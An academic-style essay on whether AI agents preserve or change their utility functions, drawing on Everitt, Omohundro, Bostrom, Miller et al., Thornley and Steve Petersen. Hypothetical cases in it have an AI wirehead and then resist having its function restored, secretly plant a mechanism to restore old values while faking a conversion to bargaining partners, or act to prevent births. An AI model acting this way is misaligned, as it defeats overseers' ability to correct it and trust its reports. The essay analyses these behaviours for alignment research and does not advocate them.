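Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It finds a bug that lets it submit, instead of a move, a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent submits the command and then only has to prevent anyone from changing the function back. A realistic agent would not submit it, because a successor that assigned a utility of 1 to every position would play worse chess. The paper proves that no policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that always installs the constant function, because that policy scores 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 −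 γ), which is the most any agent can get.

Suppose we divide all the welfare totals by 100,000 to put them between 0 and 1. Then Keep scores 0.005 on the fixed-list view, Replace scores 0.2 on the total view, and every outcome scores 1 on the constant function. If γ is 0.9 and each outcome earns the same score at every step, the discounted sums are 0.05, 2 and 10. The AI prefers the total view to its present values, but it prefers the constant function to both. Once it has installed that function, it is indifferent between Keep, Replace and a world with nobody in it.

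Even the hedonistic agent's preference for the total view over the fixed-list view depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying every score in a utility function by the same positive number leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. If we multiply the fixed-list scores by 200, Keep scores 1 and Replace still scores 0. The hedonistic agent would choose this rescaled function over the total view and continue protecting the ten people. It responds to the size of a score, which is not evidence for either view, whereas someone correcting a moral mistake responds to a reason, such as a circular ranking.

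*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* discusses wireheading, where a system that seems to pursue some goal finds that it can directly raise the internal counter that measures its progress. The paper concludes that we were wrong about the system's goal, which was a high number on the counter all along. Everitt and colleagues reserve the word "wireheading" for tampering with evidence or reward from outside, but the same explanation fits their hedonistic agent. On this description, the agent's final goal was always a high score. Concern for the ten people was a way to get one, and the agent gave it up as soon as it found a better way.

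### The timing problem

A designer can make an AI keep its values by using the realistic formula, but that leaves open whether rationality requires an agent to work that way. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that it doesn't. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines "instrumental rationality" in almost the same words as they define means-rationality, and says that by almost any account it is an important part of practical rationality.

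An ends-rational AI might decide it has no good reason to ignore the thousand new people, and so change its goal. Southan thinks it is trivial to show that ends-rationality can lead to goal change. But Omohundro and Bostrom meant their claim to hold for agents that never assess their ends, so the paper examines what means-rationality alone requires.

The paper answers that an agent who drops a goal never fails a goal it still has. In the online discussion, Southan and a critic tested this answer on the case of Ronya, who wants to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to drop the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She doesn't fail a goal she still has, because there was no cake on Monday and she had dropped the goal before her friend's offer. Southan, Ward and Semler would describe the AI that accepts the patch in the same way. The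 ten were alive and well while it cared about them, and it killed them only after it had adopted the total view, when killing them was the best means to its new goal.

One version of what the paper calls the delay objection is that Marian goes wrong when she decides to let her goal of a blue wall lapse. Means-irrationality is knowingly failing to take a necessary means to an end you have. Marian knows that she will finish painting only if she keeps wanting to, so keeping the goal is itself a necessary means to a blue wall, and on this objection she is means-irrational when she decides to let it lapse.

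Southan and his co-authors accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your goal. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent then fails only after the goal has gone and so never fails to achieve a goal it has at the time. The critic answers that failing to achieve a goal is not what makes someone means-irrational. We judge people by what they did about a goal while they had it, even if a week of rain makes a careful painter fail or a neighbour finishes the job for a careless one.

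Another participant argued that dropping the goal is worse by Ronya's own standard. Suppose her goal is to minimise the occasions when someone offers her cake and she doesn't eat it. If she keeps the goal there will be none, and if she drops it there will be one. Southan counts none either way, because once she has dropped the goal, refusing cake on Tuesday is no longer a failure of her goal. He says she can judge the future by her present goal and still take into account that she won't have it then.

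The disagreement is about whether a goal applies only while the agent has it. Some desires do work this way. If I want ice cream tomorrow afternoon, I want it on the assumption that I will still feel like it, and it would be silly to take a pill tonight to make sure I do. Southan's way of counting is right for desires like that. But the AI's function has no such condition. It assigns 0 to a future in which the ten people are dead, whether or not the AI still cares by then. If the AI accepts the patch for nothing in return, knowing what will follow, it chooses 0 over 500 by the only standard it has. So the delay objection succeeds against the AI in this case.

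The theory of instrumental rationality provides a better defence of dropping a goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, a wide-scope requirement forbids having an end and believing that some means is necessary for it while not intending the means. An agent can meet the requirement by intending the means, dropping the end or giving up the belief, and the requirement does not specify which. Critics object that these are not equally rational, since giving up the belief seems worse than the other two.

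On this account, an AI can stop caring about the ten without breaking the wide-scope requirement, provided it stops before it decides to accept the patch. If it decides to accept while it still cares, it has the end, knows that refusing is necessary and does not refuse, which the requirement forbids. If it stops caring first, perhaps because an argument has persuaded it, it no longer has an end that refusing would serve. The requirement therefore allows the AI to change its mind, but not to order a rewrite that goes against its present aims. A pure maximiser of a fixed function cannot change its mind in this way, because only an action can change its function, and its current function determines its actions.

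Southan also said that he was not predicting that AIs will drop their goals. When a participant suggested that the paper restated Everitt and colleagues' theorem about hedonistic agents, he replied that a hedonistic agent has something to gain from a new utility function, whereas he claims only that means-rationality does not forbid the change. He agrees that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and so is usually rational.

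The timing argument doesn't support a move to the total view either. Southan describes a person who aims to have consistent values, then abandons that goal and adopts inconsistent ones. On his account, this person is not instrumentally irrational. If an AI can likewise stop caring about the ten people without being instrumentally irrational, it can also stop caring about consistency, and it would then lose one of the reasons it might have had to repair its values.

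### Agents with random desires

Even if agents don't have to preserve their goals, those we know nothing about could still have a strong tendency to do so. Gallow tests this by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, and drawing her desires at random, so that on average no outcome is more desirable to her than any other.

If Sia makes a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. The bias towards keeping her desires appears only when she has later choices to make. Suppose she decides whether to change her desires and then chooses between *a* and *b*, and the changed desires would certainly lead her to choose *a*. If she changes them she gets *a*, and if she keeps them she gets whichever of the two she prefers. Gallow allows that she may also care about whether her desires change, so that getting *a* with her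 old desires and with the new ones are different outcomes, but even then she is more than 50% likely to keep them.

If the desirability of each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, the chance that Sia keeps her desires is exactly two in three. She compares one outcome she could get by changing them with two she could get by keeping them, and each of the three is equally likely to be the best. With ten options at the second stage instead of two, the chance rises to ten in eleven. So an agent with random desires that faced the engineer's patch, with Replace as *a* and Keep as *b*, would probably refuse it, even though it has no particular concern for the ten. Refusing leaves it free to choose Replace tomorrow if it wants to.

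The bias has exceptions, and Gallow gives a case where changing desires is the best plan. Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes her want to press the left again. If she insists on keeping her present desire, she can never press the left button. Gallow makes no claim about how often a real superintelligence would face decisions like the one with *a* and *b*, since he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all possible decisions.

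This supports Omohundro and Bostrom's general claim, but it adds little to the case of the fixed-list AI, because we already know what that AI wants and can compare 500 with 0 directly. It also gives no reason to expect the AI's first values to be person-affecting, because developers do not choose an AI's desires at random.

### Threats and bargains

Sia's buttons reward her for changing her desires, and in the real world other people could reward an AI for doing the same. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström 2020), the published version of the preprint that discusses wireheading, lists three conditions that probably hold in most cases where an AI wants to change its utility function: the AI expects to do better by its old function if it makes the change, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents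 can observe its utility function at least in part.

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can sometimes do better by its old utility function if it gives that function up, because the change is itself part of the best behaviour. In their example, a villain holds a gun to your head and has a scanner that reads your utility function. Unless you change it, he will shoot you and destroy everything you value. Because he can read the function, you can't fool him by keeping it and acting as though you had changed.

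Suppose the villain orders the fixed-list AI to adopt the total view and will kill the ten people if it refuses. Refusing is worth 0. If there is a 40% chance that the AI's successor will get the opportunity to choose Replace, obeying is worth 0.6 × 500 = 300, so the AI should obey. The theorem about realistic agents does not rule this out, because it assumes that what the agent observes is independent of the function it has installed, and the scanner violates that assumption. If Replace is certain to be available, the threat gives the AI no reason to obey, because the ten die either way.

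A bargain can have the same effect without a threat. Suppose that the ten people have an illness, and that another AI, which holds the total view, has a cure that would raise each of them from 50 units to 80. In return, it wants the fixed-list AI to create a thousand new people at 20 units each, which would lower each of the ten by one unit. The fixed-list AI would like this deal, since it would raise the ten people's total from 500 units to 790. But once they have the cure, the fixed-list AI could break its promise and leave them with 800. The other AI foresees this, so it withholds the cure.

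The preprint describes the same problem in a game in which Alice won't be nice to an AI because she expects it to withhold the reward it promised. It proposes that the AI change its utility function where others can see. The fixed-list AI could give 3% weight to the total view and 97% to its list. The scores are then as follows.

| Outcome | Original function | With 3% on the total view |
|---|---|---|
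| No deal | 500 | 500 |
| Cure, promise broken | 800 | 800 |
| Cure, promise kept | 790 | 1,390 |
| Cure, then Replace | 0 | 600 |

The rewrite succeeds by the AI's original function. The new function makes the AI want to keep its promise, so the partner hands over the cure and the ten end up with 790 in total. If the AI later has to choose only between leaving the ten at 80 each and replacing them, it still protects them, because the new function assigns 800 to leaving them and 600 to replacing them.

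The safety margin is thin, though. At a weight of 5%, Replace would score 1,000 and the ten would die. Even at 3%, each new person with 20 units adds 0.6 to the score, so the AI would replace the ten with any group of more than 1,333. A small weight on the total view can decide the outcome because that view counts everybody, not just the ten. If the AI's partner cared only about its conduct, the AI could give the total view no weight and instead adopt a penalty of 50 points for breaking a promise. That would reduce the score for cheating to 750, below the 790 for keeping its word.

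A second bargain could undo the first. The preprint describes a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and, to trust each other, both adopt a utility function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then meet a third, powerful AI that likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new function, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace are worth more than the lost paperclips, so they agree. After two voluntary changes, the paperclip maximiser wants to get rid of paperclips.

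The fixed-list AI could change in the same way. Suppose that after the first deal, someone offers to create 50,000 people at 20 units each if the AI fully adopts the total view and gives up the resources that keep the ten alive. Its new function values this at 3% of a million, or 30,000, far more than 1,390, so the AI accepts. It has moved from a person-affecting view to the total view in two steps. Its values at the time gave it good reason to take each step, and it never found a contradiction in any of them.

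An AI that foresaw this could, when it first changed its function, add a rule against any further change that would make things worse by the original one. The first deal passes this test, because 790 is more than 500, and the second fails. But the AI would also have reason, by its original function, to add a hidden mechanism that restored that function once the ten had their cure. According to the preprint, other agents will suspect such tricks and look for evidence of a change that is hard to fake. An AI that announced a conversion to the total view might be lying, since the best result by its old function is usually to get the benefits of changing without actually changing.

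Strategic pressure pushes the AI towards whatever its partners want, which need not be the total view. The thousand possible people cannot offer a cure or make a threat. In the story that opens the paper by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser first gives weight to its programmers' desires, because they could turn it off, and later to the flourishing of humanity, because people outside its circle of concern would have reason to fear it. A fixed-list AI in that position would probably extend its list to other living people, but it would have a selfish reason to count the unborn only if someone powerful cared about them.

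Threats could also make the AI's behaviour harsher. Anyone who can hurt the ten can blackmail an AI that cares only about them, so the AI might benefit from visibly adopting a strong aversion to giving in. Blackmailers would then have nothing to gain. If one carried out a threat anyway, the AI would let the ten suffer, whereas under its original function it would have given in.

How much an AI changes its utility function depends on the competition it faces. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is by far the most powerful agent to leave its function unchanged, and one with a few serious rivals to make some changes. At the other extreme, they imagine many AIs with the same technology competing for the resources they need to survive, where falling slightly behind is fatal and the AIs fail to agree on limits. Each AI then gains by giving up a little more of its original goal to become a more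 attractive ally or a more frightening enemy. The survivors may end up with nearly the same function, whatever they started with, and it would give very little weight to the ten people or to the thousand.

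## An agent whose values follow whoever exists, or that can be exploited

The fixed-list AI changes in response to threats and bargains only because someone outside gives it an incentive. Some other AIs would have a reason to change that comes from their own values. An AI that counts whoever exists when it acts will have different concerns each time someone is born or dies. An AI that ranks outcomes in a circle, as in the case of Pat, Quinn and Ray, can lose resources by acting on its ranking.

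### A list that grows overnight

*Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses people who care about children going hungry today but not about people who might exist later. It calls such views presentist. On a presentist view, an act can be good or bad only if it is good or bad for someone who exists at the time of the act.

Suppose ten people exist today and five more will exist tomorrow, whatever a presentist AI does. The AI has 150 units of resources that it cannot spend until tomorrow. Each unit will produce 1 unit of welfare if it goes to the ten and 2 if it goes to the five.

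Tomorrow the AI will count all fifteen people. It will score helping the ten at 150 and helping the five newcomers at 300, so it will give everything to the newcomers. Today it counts only the ten, so it scores helping them at 150 and helping the newcomers at 0. Splitting the resources doesn't remove the conflict. If x units go to the newcomers, today's score is 150 − x and tomorrow's is 150 + x, so any change in x that raises one score lowers the other by the same amount.

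An AI that scores the whole future by its present values can therefore gain 150 by making its current list permanent tonight, before the five arrive. It would do so even if the rewrite used up 149 units of resources, because the last unit would still go to the ten, for a score of 1 rather than 0. The AI would be protecting its present aims from a later self, as Omohundro predicts, though in one sense it would also be changing its values, since it would give up its rule of counting whoever exists.

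This argument is derived from the two scores and is not an established result about AI. The nearest case in the population literature seems to be in Broome's *The Welfare Economics of Population* (1996), which discusses a couple who could give their two children either 6 and 1 or 4 and 4. Under Dasgupta's weighting, the second child counts in full only once she is conceived, so the parents should aim for 6 and 1 before then and for 4 and 4 afterwards. Broome finds this implausible.

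Dasgupta asked in 1988 whether the parents could ethically defend binding themselves in advance, even if they were able to. Broome thinks the most plausible answer is no, because a child who will exist on either plan should count in full. That is a good reason for parents not to bind themselves, but it wouldn't persuade an AI that simply maximises today's score.

Dasgupta's theory avoids the problem with a two-stage procedure. The decision-maker first finds the best option for each possible population, using that population's own weights. The people who exist now then choose among those options using their own weights. In the AI's case the same fifteen people exist on every plan, so the first stage determines the outcome and the newcomers get everything. If the births were optional, and the five newcomers still had no weight today, the ten would compare 150 without them to 0 with them and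 decide against having them. *Partha Dasgupta. Time and the Generations*, a review of Dasgupta's later book, describes parents in this position, who know in advance that they will want to share equally with any child they have. The theory recommends a smaller population than the total view does.

A presentist AI could reach a similar conclusion without Dasgupta's procedure. If it prevented the five from existing, it would later have only the ten to help, and today's score would be 150, just as if it had fixed the list. If prevention were easier than the rewrite, the AI would prefer it. So an AI that sees nothing good or bad in creating people could still have a reason to stop births, because newcomers would compete for its later help.

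Fixing the list makes the AI's values consistent over time but moves them further from the total view, under which everything would go to the five. The gap widens over the years. Once the last of the ten has died, the AI scores every outcome at 0, whereas a presentist AI would still care about whoever was alive. Listing all fifteen people tonight would have been just as consistent, but the AI rejects that option because the result scores 0 by its current values. The list also depends on when the AI can fix it, since an AI that first learned to rewrite itself a day later would list all fifteen.

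The derivation doesn't apply to an AI that cares today about how tomorrow goes for whoever exists tomorrow. That AI adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each moment, which amounts to the total view, and it would choose Replace.

If a presentist AI doesn't rewrite itself, someone can profit from its changes of mind. Tonight they offer to lock the resources away for the ten, for a fee of 10 units. The AI accepts, because the ten would then get 140 instead of 0. Tomorrow they offer to undo the lock for another 10. The AI accepts again, because giving the remaining 130 units to the newcomers produces 260 units of welfare, while keeping the lock produces 140. The five end up with 260 instead of 300, and the ten get nothing, as they would have without the lock. An AI that foresaw this would want a lock that its later self wouldn't want to undo, and it could get one by rewriting its values.

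### Paying to go round in a circle

An AI with cyclic preferences can lose resources in a similar way even if its values never change. In the case of Pat, Quinn and Ray, it prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Suppose the AI has arranged for A, and a broker charges 1 unit of resources for each change of plan. If the AI cares more about each improvement than about the fee, it will pay to switch from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. It then has its original plan and 3 fewer units. Philosophers call this a money pump. An AI with 30 units could go through the cycle ten times before running out.

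Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets a stricter standard. The agent must pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. The broker's simple scheme doesn't meet this standard. An AI that knows there will be exactly three offers can see that accepting C will lead it to A, which is worse than B, so it pays once to get B and then stops.

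A different sequence of offers can exploit even an AI that looks ahead. Suppose the AI already has B and can pay 1 unit to keep it for good. If it doesn't pay, it can take A, and if it declines A, it chooses between taking C and keeping B for free. At the last step it would take C, because it prefers C to B. Foreseeing this, it would take A at the step before, because it prefers A to C. So it pays at the start, because it prefers B to A even after the fee. It could have kept B for free by not paying and then turning down both A and C.

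Would losses like these lead the AI to repair its ranking? AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) suggests that, without outside intervention, something like four conditions must hold:

- The agent can detect the problem in its preferences.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
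- It is in a position to alter its own preferences.

A capable AI could probably detect the circle, especially if it kept accounts. It is harder to establish how likely the AI is to lose anything, because a broker would have to know its preferences, want to exploit them and control whether Pat, Quinn or Ray comes into existence. Anyone with that power could also lie to the AI or threaten the people it cares about. Removing the circle would not prevent this, so the AI's effort might be better spent on learning to detect lies.

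A group can function with this flaw. Company boards vote by majority, even though majority preferences can be cyclic. If one director ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The condition about motivation is not obvious, because an agent could instead conclude that losing the money was good, since the loss is equivalent to a series of exchanges that were each good, as AI Impacts points out. Katja Grace, the main author of that page, gives a more ordinary example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The customer wanted to spend some time in Paris and then come home, and lost nothing. Grace was answering Rohin Shah, who had argued that coherence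 implies nothing about how an AI will act, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function.

Grace replies that coherence depends on what the agent wants, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function to fit its behaviour. If the AI has no desire to move through the three plans and would rather have its 3 units, it has a reason to change. This seems right, but the AI could change by giving up its wish to save resources instead of its ranking. Grace admits that it isn't clear whether an incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards, but she guesses that in practice such creatures often do.

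An AI that cannot alter its own preferences might still become more coherent. Grace notes that designers' incentives and training processes both favour removing wasteful behaviour, and that coherent agents may have a competitive advantage over incoherent ones. But if developers found their AI repeatedly buying the same plan, they would presumably replace its ranking with one they liked. AI Impacts doubts that pressure towards coherence adds much here to developers' existing wish for an AI whose preferences match their own.

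Even when every condition holds, the pressure may be weak. Grace observes that people are still incoherent about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, after hundreds of thousands of years in which evolution could have corrected them.

### Which repair stops the loss

The broker can't exploit an AI whose ranking has no cycle. On the total view, the average view and every critical-level view with a constant threshold, A, B and C are equally good, so no swap is worth a fee. An AI whose fixed list contains only Pat and Quinn would never pay to leave A. The money pump is therefore an argument against cyclic rankings, and it doesn't favour the total view over any of these alternatives.

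Grace's guess about how agents reform themselves may even count against the total view. She expects an agent to end up close to where it started, but with less conflict. For example, a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a wish to ride a dolphin. The AI can break its circle by reversing just one verdict, for instance by putting C above A while keeping B above A and C above B, whereas the total view reverses all three.

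But counting verdicts is a crude way to measure closeness. The three comparisons have the same structure, so reversing only one is arbitrary, and an AI that wanted to treat similar cases the same way might prefer to judge all three as ties. It would then still have to choose between the total view, the average view and the critical-level views.

The repair would also be a loss by the AI's present values. A successor that ranked C above A would pay to move from A to C, a move the present AI thinks makes things worse even when it is free. So the AI might look for a way to stop the losses without changing its ranking.

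Resolute choice is one such way. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) distinguishes three ways of choosing over time. A naive agent picks its favourite plan at each step, so it may switch plans along the way. A sophisticated agent works backwards from what it predicts it will choose later. A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out, even if a later step goes against its preferences at the time. Petersen takes the idea of a resolute agent from McClennen.

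The AI that paid 1 unit to keep B was sophisticated, and it paid because it predicted that it would otherwise take A. A resolute AI could plan to turn down every offer and keep B for free. It would still prefer C to B when the broker offered C at the end, but it would stick to the plan. It can't use its circular ranking to decide whether to aim for A, B or C, because each is worse than one of the others. But if it picks any of them, even at random, it avoids paying for something it could have kept.

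The presentist AI could also be resolute, deciding today to help the ten and doing so tomorrow, even though its values would by then favour the five. It wouldn't need to rewrite anything, but the newcomers would still get nothing. If it were naive, it would make the same plan today but abandon it tomorrow, and the newcomers would get all 150 units.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Omohundro predicts that a self-improving AI will come to behave as if it had a single utility function, which requires more than removing circles from its preferences. He expects this because he thinks any other agent has vulnerabilities that waste resources. AI safety researchers often support this view with "coherence theorems", which they say show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its behaviour can be represented as maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the average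 utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that no theorem shows that an agent must be representable as maximising expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The usual candidate, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, proves that an agent can be represented this way if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, including completeness and transitivity. But it doesn't show what happens to an agent that fails to meet them. Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem have the same limitation. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete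 and transitive preferences.

A critic in the comments offered his own theorem. Suppose an agent puts a price on moving between any two possible worlds, positive if it would pay for the move and negative if it would have to be paid, and that no route back to its starting point costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than the claim he was attacking. The two agreed about the mathematics and mostly disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or just left out an assumption.

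The missing assumption is completeness, which requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. Thornley contrasts this with choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where adding a dollar to one may not make you prefer it. He calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

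The incomparability repair depends on such gaps. An AI with a neutral range from 10 to 30 has one between Keep and Replace. If the threat of exploitation forced the AI to close that gap, it would have to give up the repair.

The AI's preferences permit a series of switches that ends in a worse outcome, but they never require it to make them. Suppose it plans to choose Keep, and call the same outcome with one unit of welfare taken from one of the ten "Keep minus one". The AI could switch from Keep to Replace, because neither is better, and then from Replace to Keep minus one for the same reason. It would end up with 499 when it could have had 500. Thornley proposes that such an agent never choose anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. Having passed up Keep, the AI would refuse Keep minus one. He shows that this policy blocks every money pump of this type without ever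 making the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices.

*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, takes the opposite side. Wentworth had once argued that an agent could harmlessly refuse to trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy, but someone then convinced him that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. Sami Petersen answers them with a formal version of a policy like Thornley's. His agent starts with the plans that are acceptable when it chooses, then rejects any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. He proves that a sophisticated agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The same holds by construction for a resolute agent, and it holds for a naive agent if the probability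 of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

The proofs assume that no cycle in the agent's ranking contains a strict preference, so they don't cover the AI that cycles through A, B and C. But they undermine the claim that an AI must adopt a complete ranking, such as the total view, to avoid exploitation.

Sami Petersen also argues that following the rule would not gradually turn an incomplete ranking into a complete one if the agent knows what choices lie ahead. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay at random. We can then predict that it will eat, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay to water. For agents that don't know what choices are coming, he proves that the gaps in the ranking remain if no new options appear, and that some remain even if they do. A commenter on his post objected that the agent still completes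 its ranking, but does it all at the first step, when it picks its plan.

The objection has some force for the ten people in the replacement choice. An AI with a neutral range can pick either Keep or Replace at the start, and no broker can make money out of it either way. If it picks Replace, Thornley's policy can work against the ten. Suppose someone offers at the last minute to call off the replacement, but one of the ten would lose one unit of welfare. The AI doesn't think Replace is better than Keep minus one. But it has already turned down Keep, so under the policy it must refuse.

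## An agent that must work out what its goal means

The AIs discussed so far began with values definite enough to compare outcomes, even if some of their rankings were circular. An AI might instead begin with a vague instruction, such as "benefit people", and have to work out what it means. It may not see making the instruction more precise as changing its goal, in which case Omohundro and Bostrom's reasons for protecting a goal wouldn't apply.

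The phrase leaves two things open. "People" could mean only those alive now or also those born later. "Benefit" could mean only making someone better off, as Narveson thinks, or also creating someone with a good life. In the case of the 150 units of resources, an AI that counts everyone who will exist whatever it does gives everything to the five newcomers. But it prefers Keep to Replace, because the thousand new people won't exist unless it creates them. It prefers Replace only if it also decides that creating people benefits them. An AI could therefore conclude that future people matter and still be a long way from the total view.

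### From paperclips to ethics

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (not Sami Petersen) argues that an AI with a vague goal might reason its way to ethics. He starts with Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to maximise paperclips. It's unclear whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, which couldn't hold any ordinary paper. It's also unclear whether a clip counts if the AI has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more clips. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, and Bostrom agrees that they have no hope of writing out a full set of human goals in code. So the AI would have to learn what its goal is.

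But to judge its final goal, the AI needs a further standard, which would then seem to be its real goal. If it changed the goal without any standard, the change would be arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

Petersen's solution is specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists of making a vague aim more specific. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we can say either that he has acquired a better final goal or that he always wanted to be happy and has found a better way to achieve it. Petersen doubts that there is a sharp line between the two. He thinks the process is guided by coherence, or how well the possible versions of a goal fit with each other and with the agent's beliefs. He first described coherence as too formal to be a goal itself. In *Machines learning values*, he allows that we could call it the agent's one fixed goal, but adds that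 no agent could pursue coherence alone, because it must already want something, such as food or pictures of paperclips.

The argument then applies coherence across time. An agent that makes a plan relies on its future self to carry it out. But software can copy itself, split or rewrite its personality, so there may be no fact about whether the system that finishes a job is the one that planned it. Bostrom suggests identifying such agents by the goals they share, which he calls teleological threads. An AI would then treat a descendant that pursued its goal much as it treats its own future self. Petersen calls both the descendant and the future self "successors".

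Petersen himself adds that the AI would also seek coherence with the goals of its predecessors, including its human designers. It aims its successors at its own goal, and it can see that its predecessors aimed it at theirs. Petersen thinks that learning what they wanted is highly relevant to learning its own goal, and may be the same thing. If they wanted clips to hold paper together, the AI should make useful clips. Even if the designer is a mad scientist who wants revenge on her old boss at an office supply store, she has predecessors too, and the AI would find no sharp line between her goals and other people's. It would end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen says is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is. He compares the result to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI to follow idealised human wishes.

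Petersen thinks there is about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. The figure is low because every claim in his argument has to be true. For example, six independent claims that are each about 82% likely have only about a 30% chance of all being true. In 2020 he called the comfort his argument offered "pretty cold".

The backward step seems weakest. An AI has a reason to pass its goal on to its successors, since this helps to achieve the goal. It has no matching reason to adopt its predecessors' goals unless it already wants to do what they meant. People can understand why their grandparents wanted them to join the family business and still not want to join it. The step is more convincing when the AI's goal is incomplete, because the AI has to fill the gap with something and its designers' purpose is a natural candidate.

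Even if every step works, the argument doesn't lead to Replace. The designers who wrote "benefit people" almost certainly didn't want the AI to kill and replace them. Many people care about their descendants, so an AI that took everyone's goals into account would give future generations some weight. But the thousand possible people have no goals to take into account. They would have some if the AI created them, but so would any other thousand people it might create. Petersen's argument supports impartiality among those who have goals, which is not the same as adding up the welfare of everyone who could exist.

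Petersen's argument about personal identity is more threatening to person-affecting values. Thomas Nagel and Parfit both tried to extend the concern we have for our future selves to other people. The standard objection, which draws on Henry Sidgwick, is that I later benefit from what I give up for my future self, but not from what I give up for you. Petersen replies that once software can be a person, copying it makes the line between "me" and "you" unclear. Suppose someone made three digital copies of one of the ten people. A fixed list wouldn't tell the AI which of them to protect, and an AI that kept meeting such cases might stop caring where one person ends and another begins. But a person shares memories and plans with her copy and not with a stranger the AI might create in her place, so blurring the line between her and the copy doesn't make the thousand newcomers a continuation of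 the ten.

Petersen accepts that his argument doesn't cover goals simple enough to program directly. Designers might specify the alloy, shape and size of one paperclip and tell an AI to make as many as possible. He is inclined to doubt that so simple a goal could support real intelligence, but admits that if it could, we would still be in serious trouble. A goal defined by a list of ten names is partly like this. The AI would still have to learn what makes a life go well and whether a digital copy of someone is still that person, but it could learn both without asking whether to add another name.

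Designers could also try to teach the goal through examples. Petersen suggests rewarding an AI for many simple signs of happiness, such as laughter, contented sighs and people's own reports, in the hope that it will look for whatever underlies them all. Since these signs come only from people who exist, the AI would learn a lot about welfare from them but almost nothing about whether not creating someone is a loss.

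An AI that can interpret its own goal might also choose the interpretation that is easiest to satisfy. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing". Whereas wishful thinking fits our beliefs to our desires, thinkful wishing fits our desires to what we can get, as when we decide that we never wanted the grapes we can't reach. If creating a thousand contented people were easier than curing ten sick ones, an AI might decide that "benefit people" had meant this all along. It would then have no better reason for holding the total view than the hedonistic agent had for installing it.

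### Giving up as little as possible

Petersen says little about how an AI should settle a conflict between its commitments. Moral philosophers usually rely on a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as adjusting principles and judgments to each other in light of argument and theory. Philosophers normally start from considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. They then look for principles that explain those judgments, and if a principle and a judgment conflict, they may revise either. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles and background theories, for instance about personal identity, and any judgment may be revised.

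Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt, whom Petersen follows, offer one way to make this precise. They treat finding coherence like planning the seating at a wedding. The planner scores each pair of guests on how well they get on, then looks for the arrangement with the highest total. In a simple version for values, an agent weights each of its commitments and adopts the consistent set that gives up the least weight.

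Suppose an AI has five commitments. The weights are invented and only illustrate the method.

- **No replacement:** it is wrong to end people's lives in order to create others (5).
- **Worse for someone:** an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone (3).
- **The child judgment:** if a worse-off child is born instead of a different, better-off child, the outcome is worse (4).
- **No Repugnant Conclusion:** Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is false (3).
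- **Simplicity:** all its verdicts should follow from one simple principle (w).

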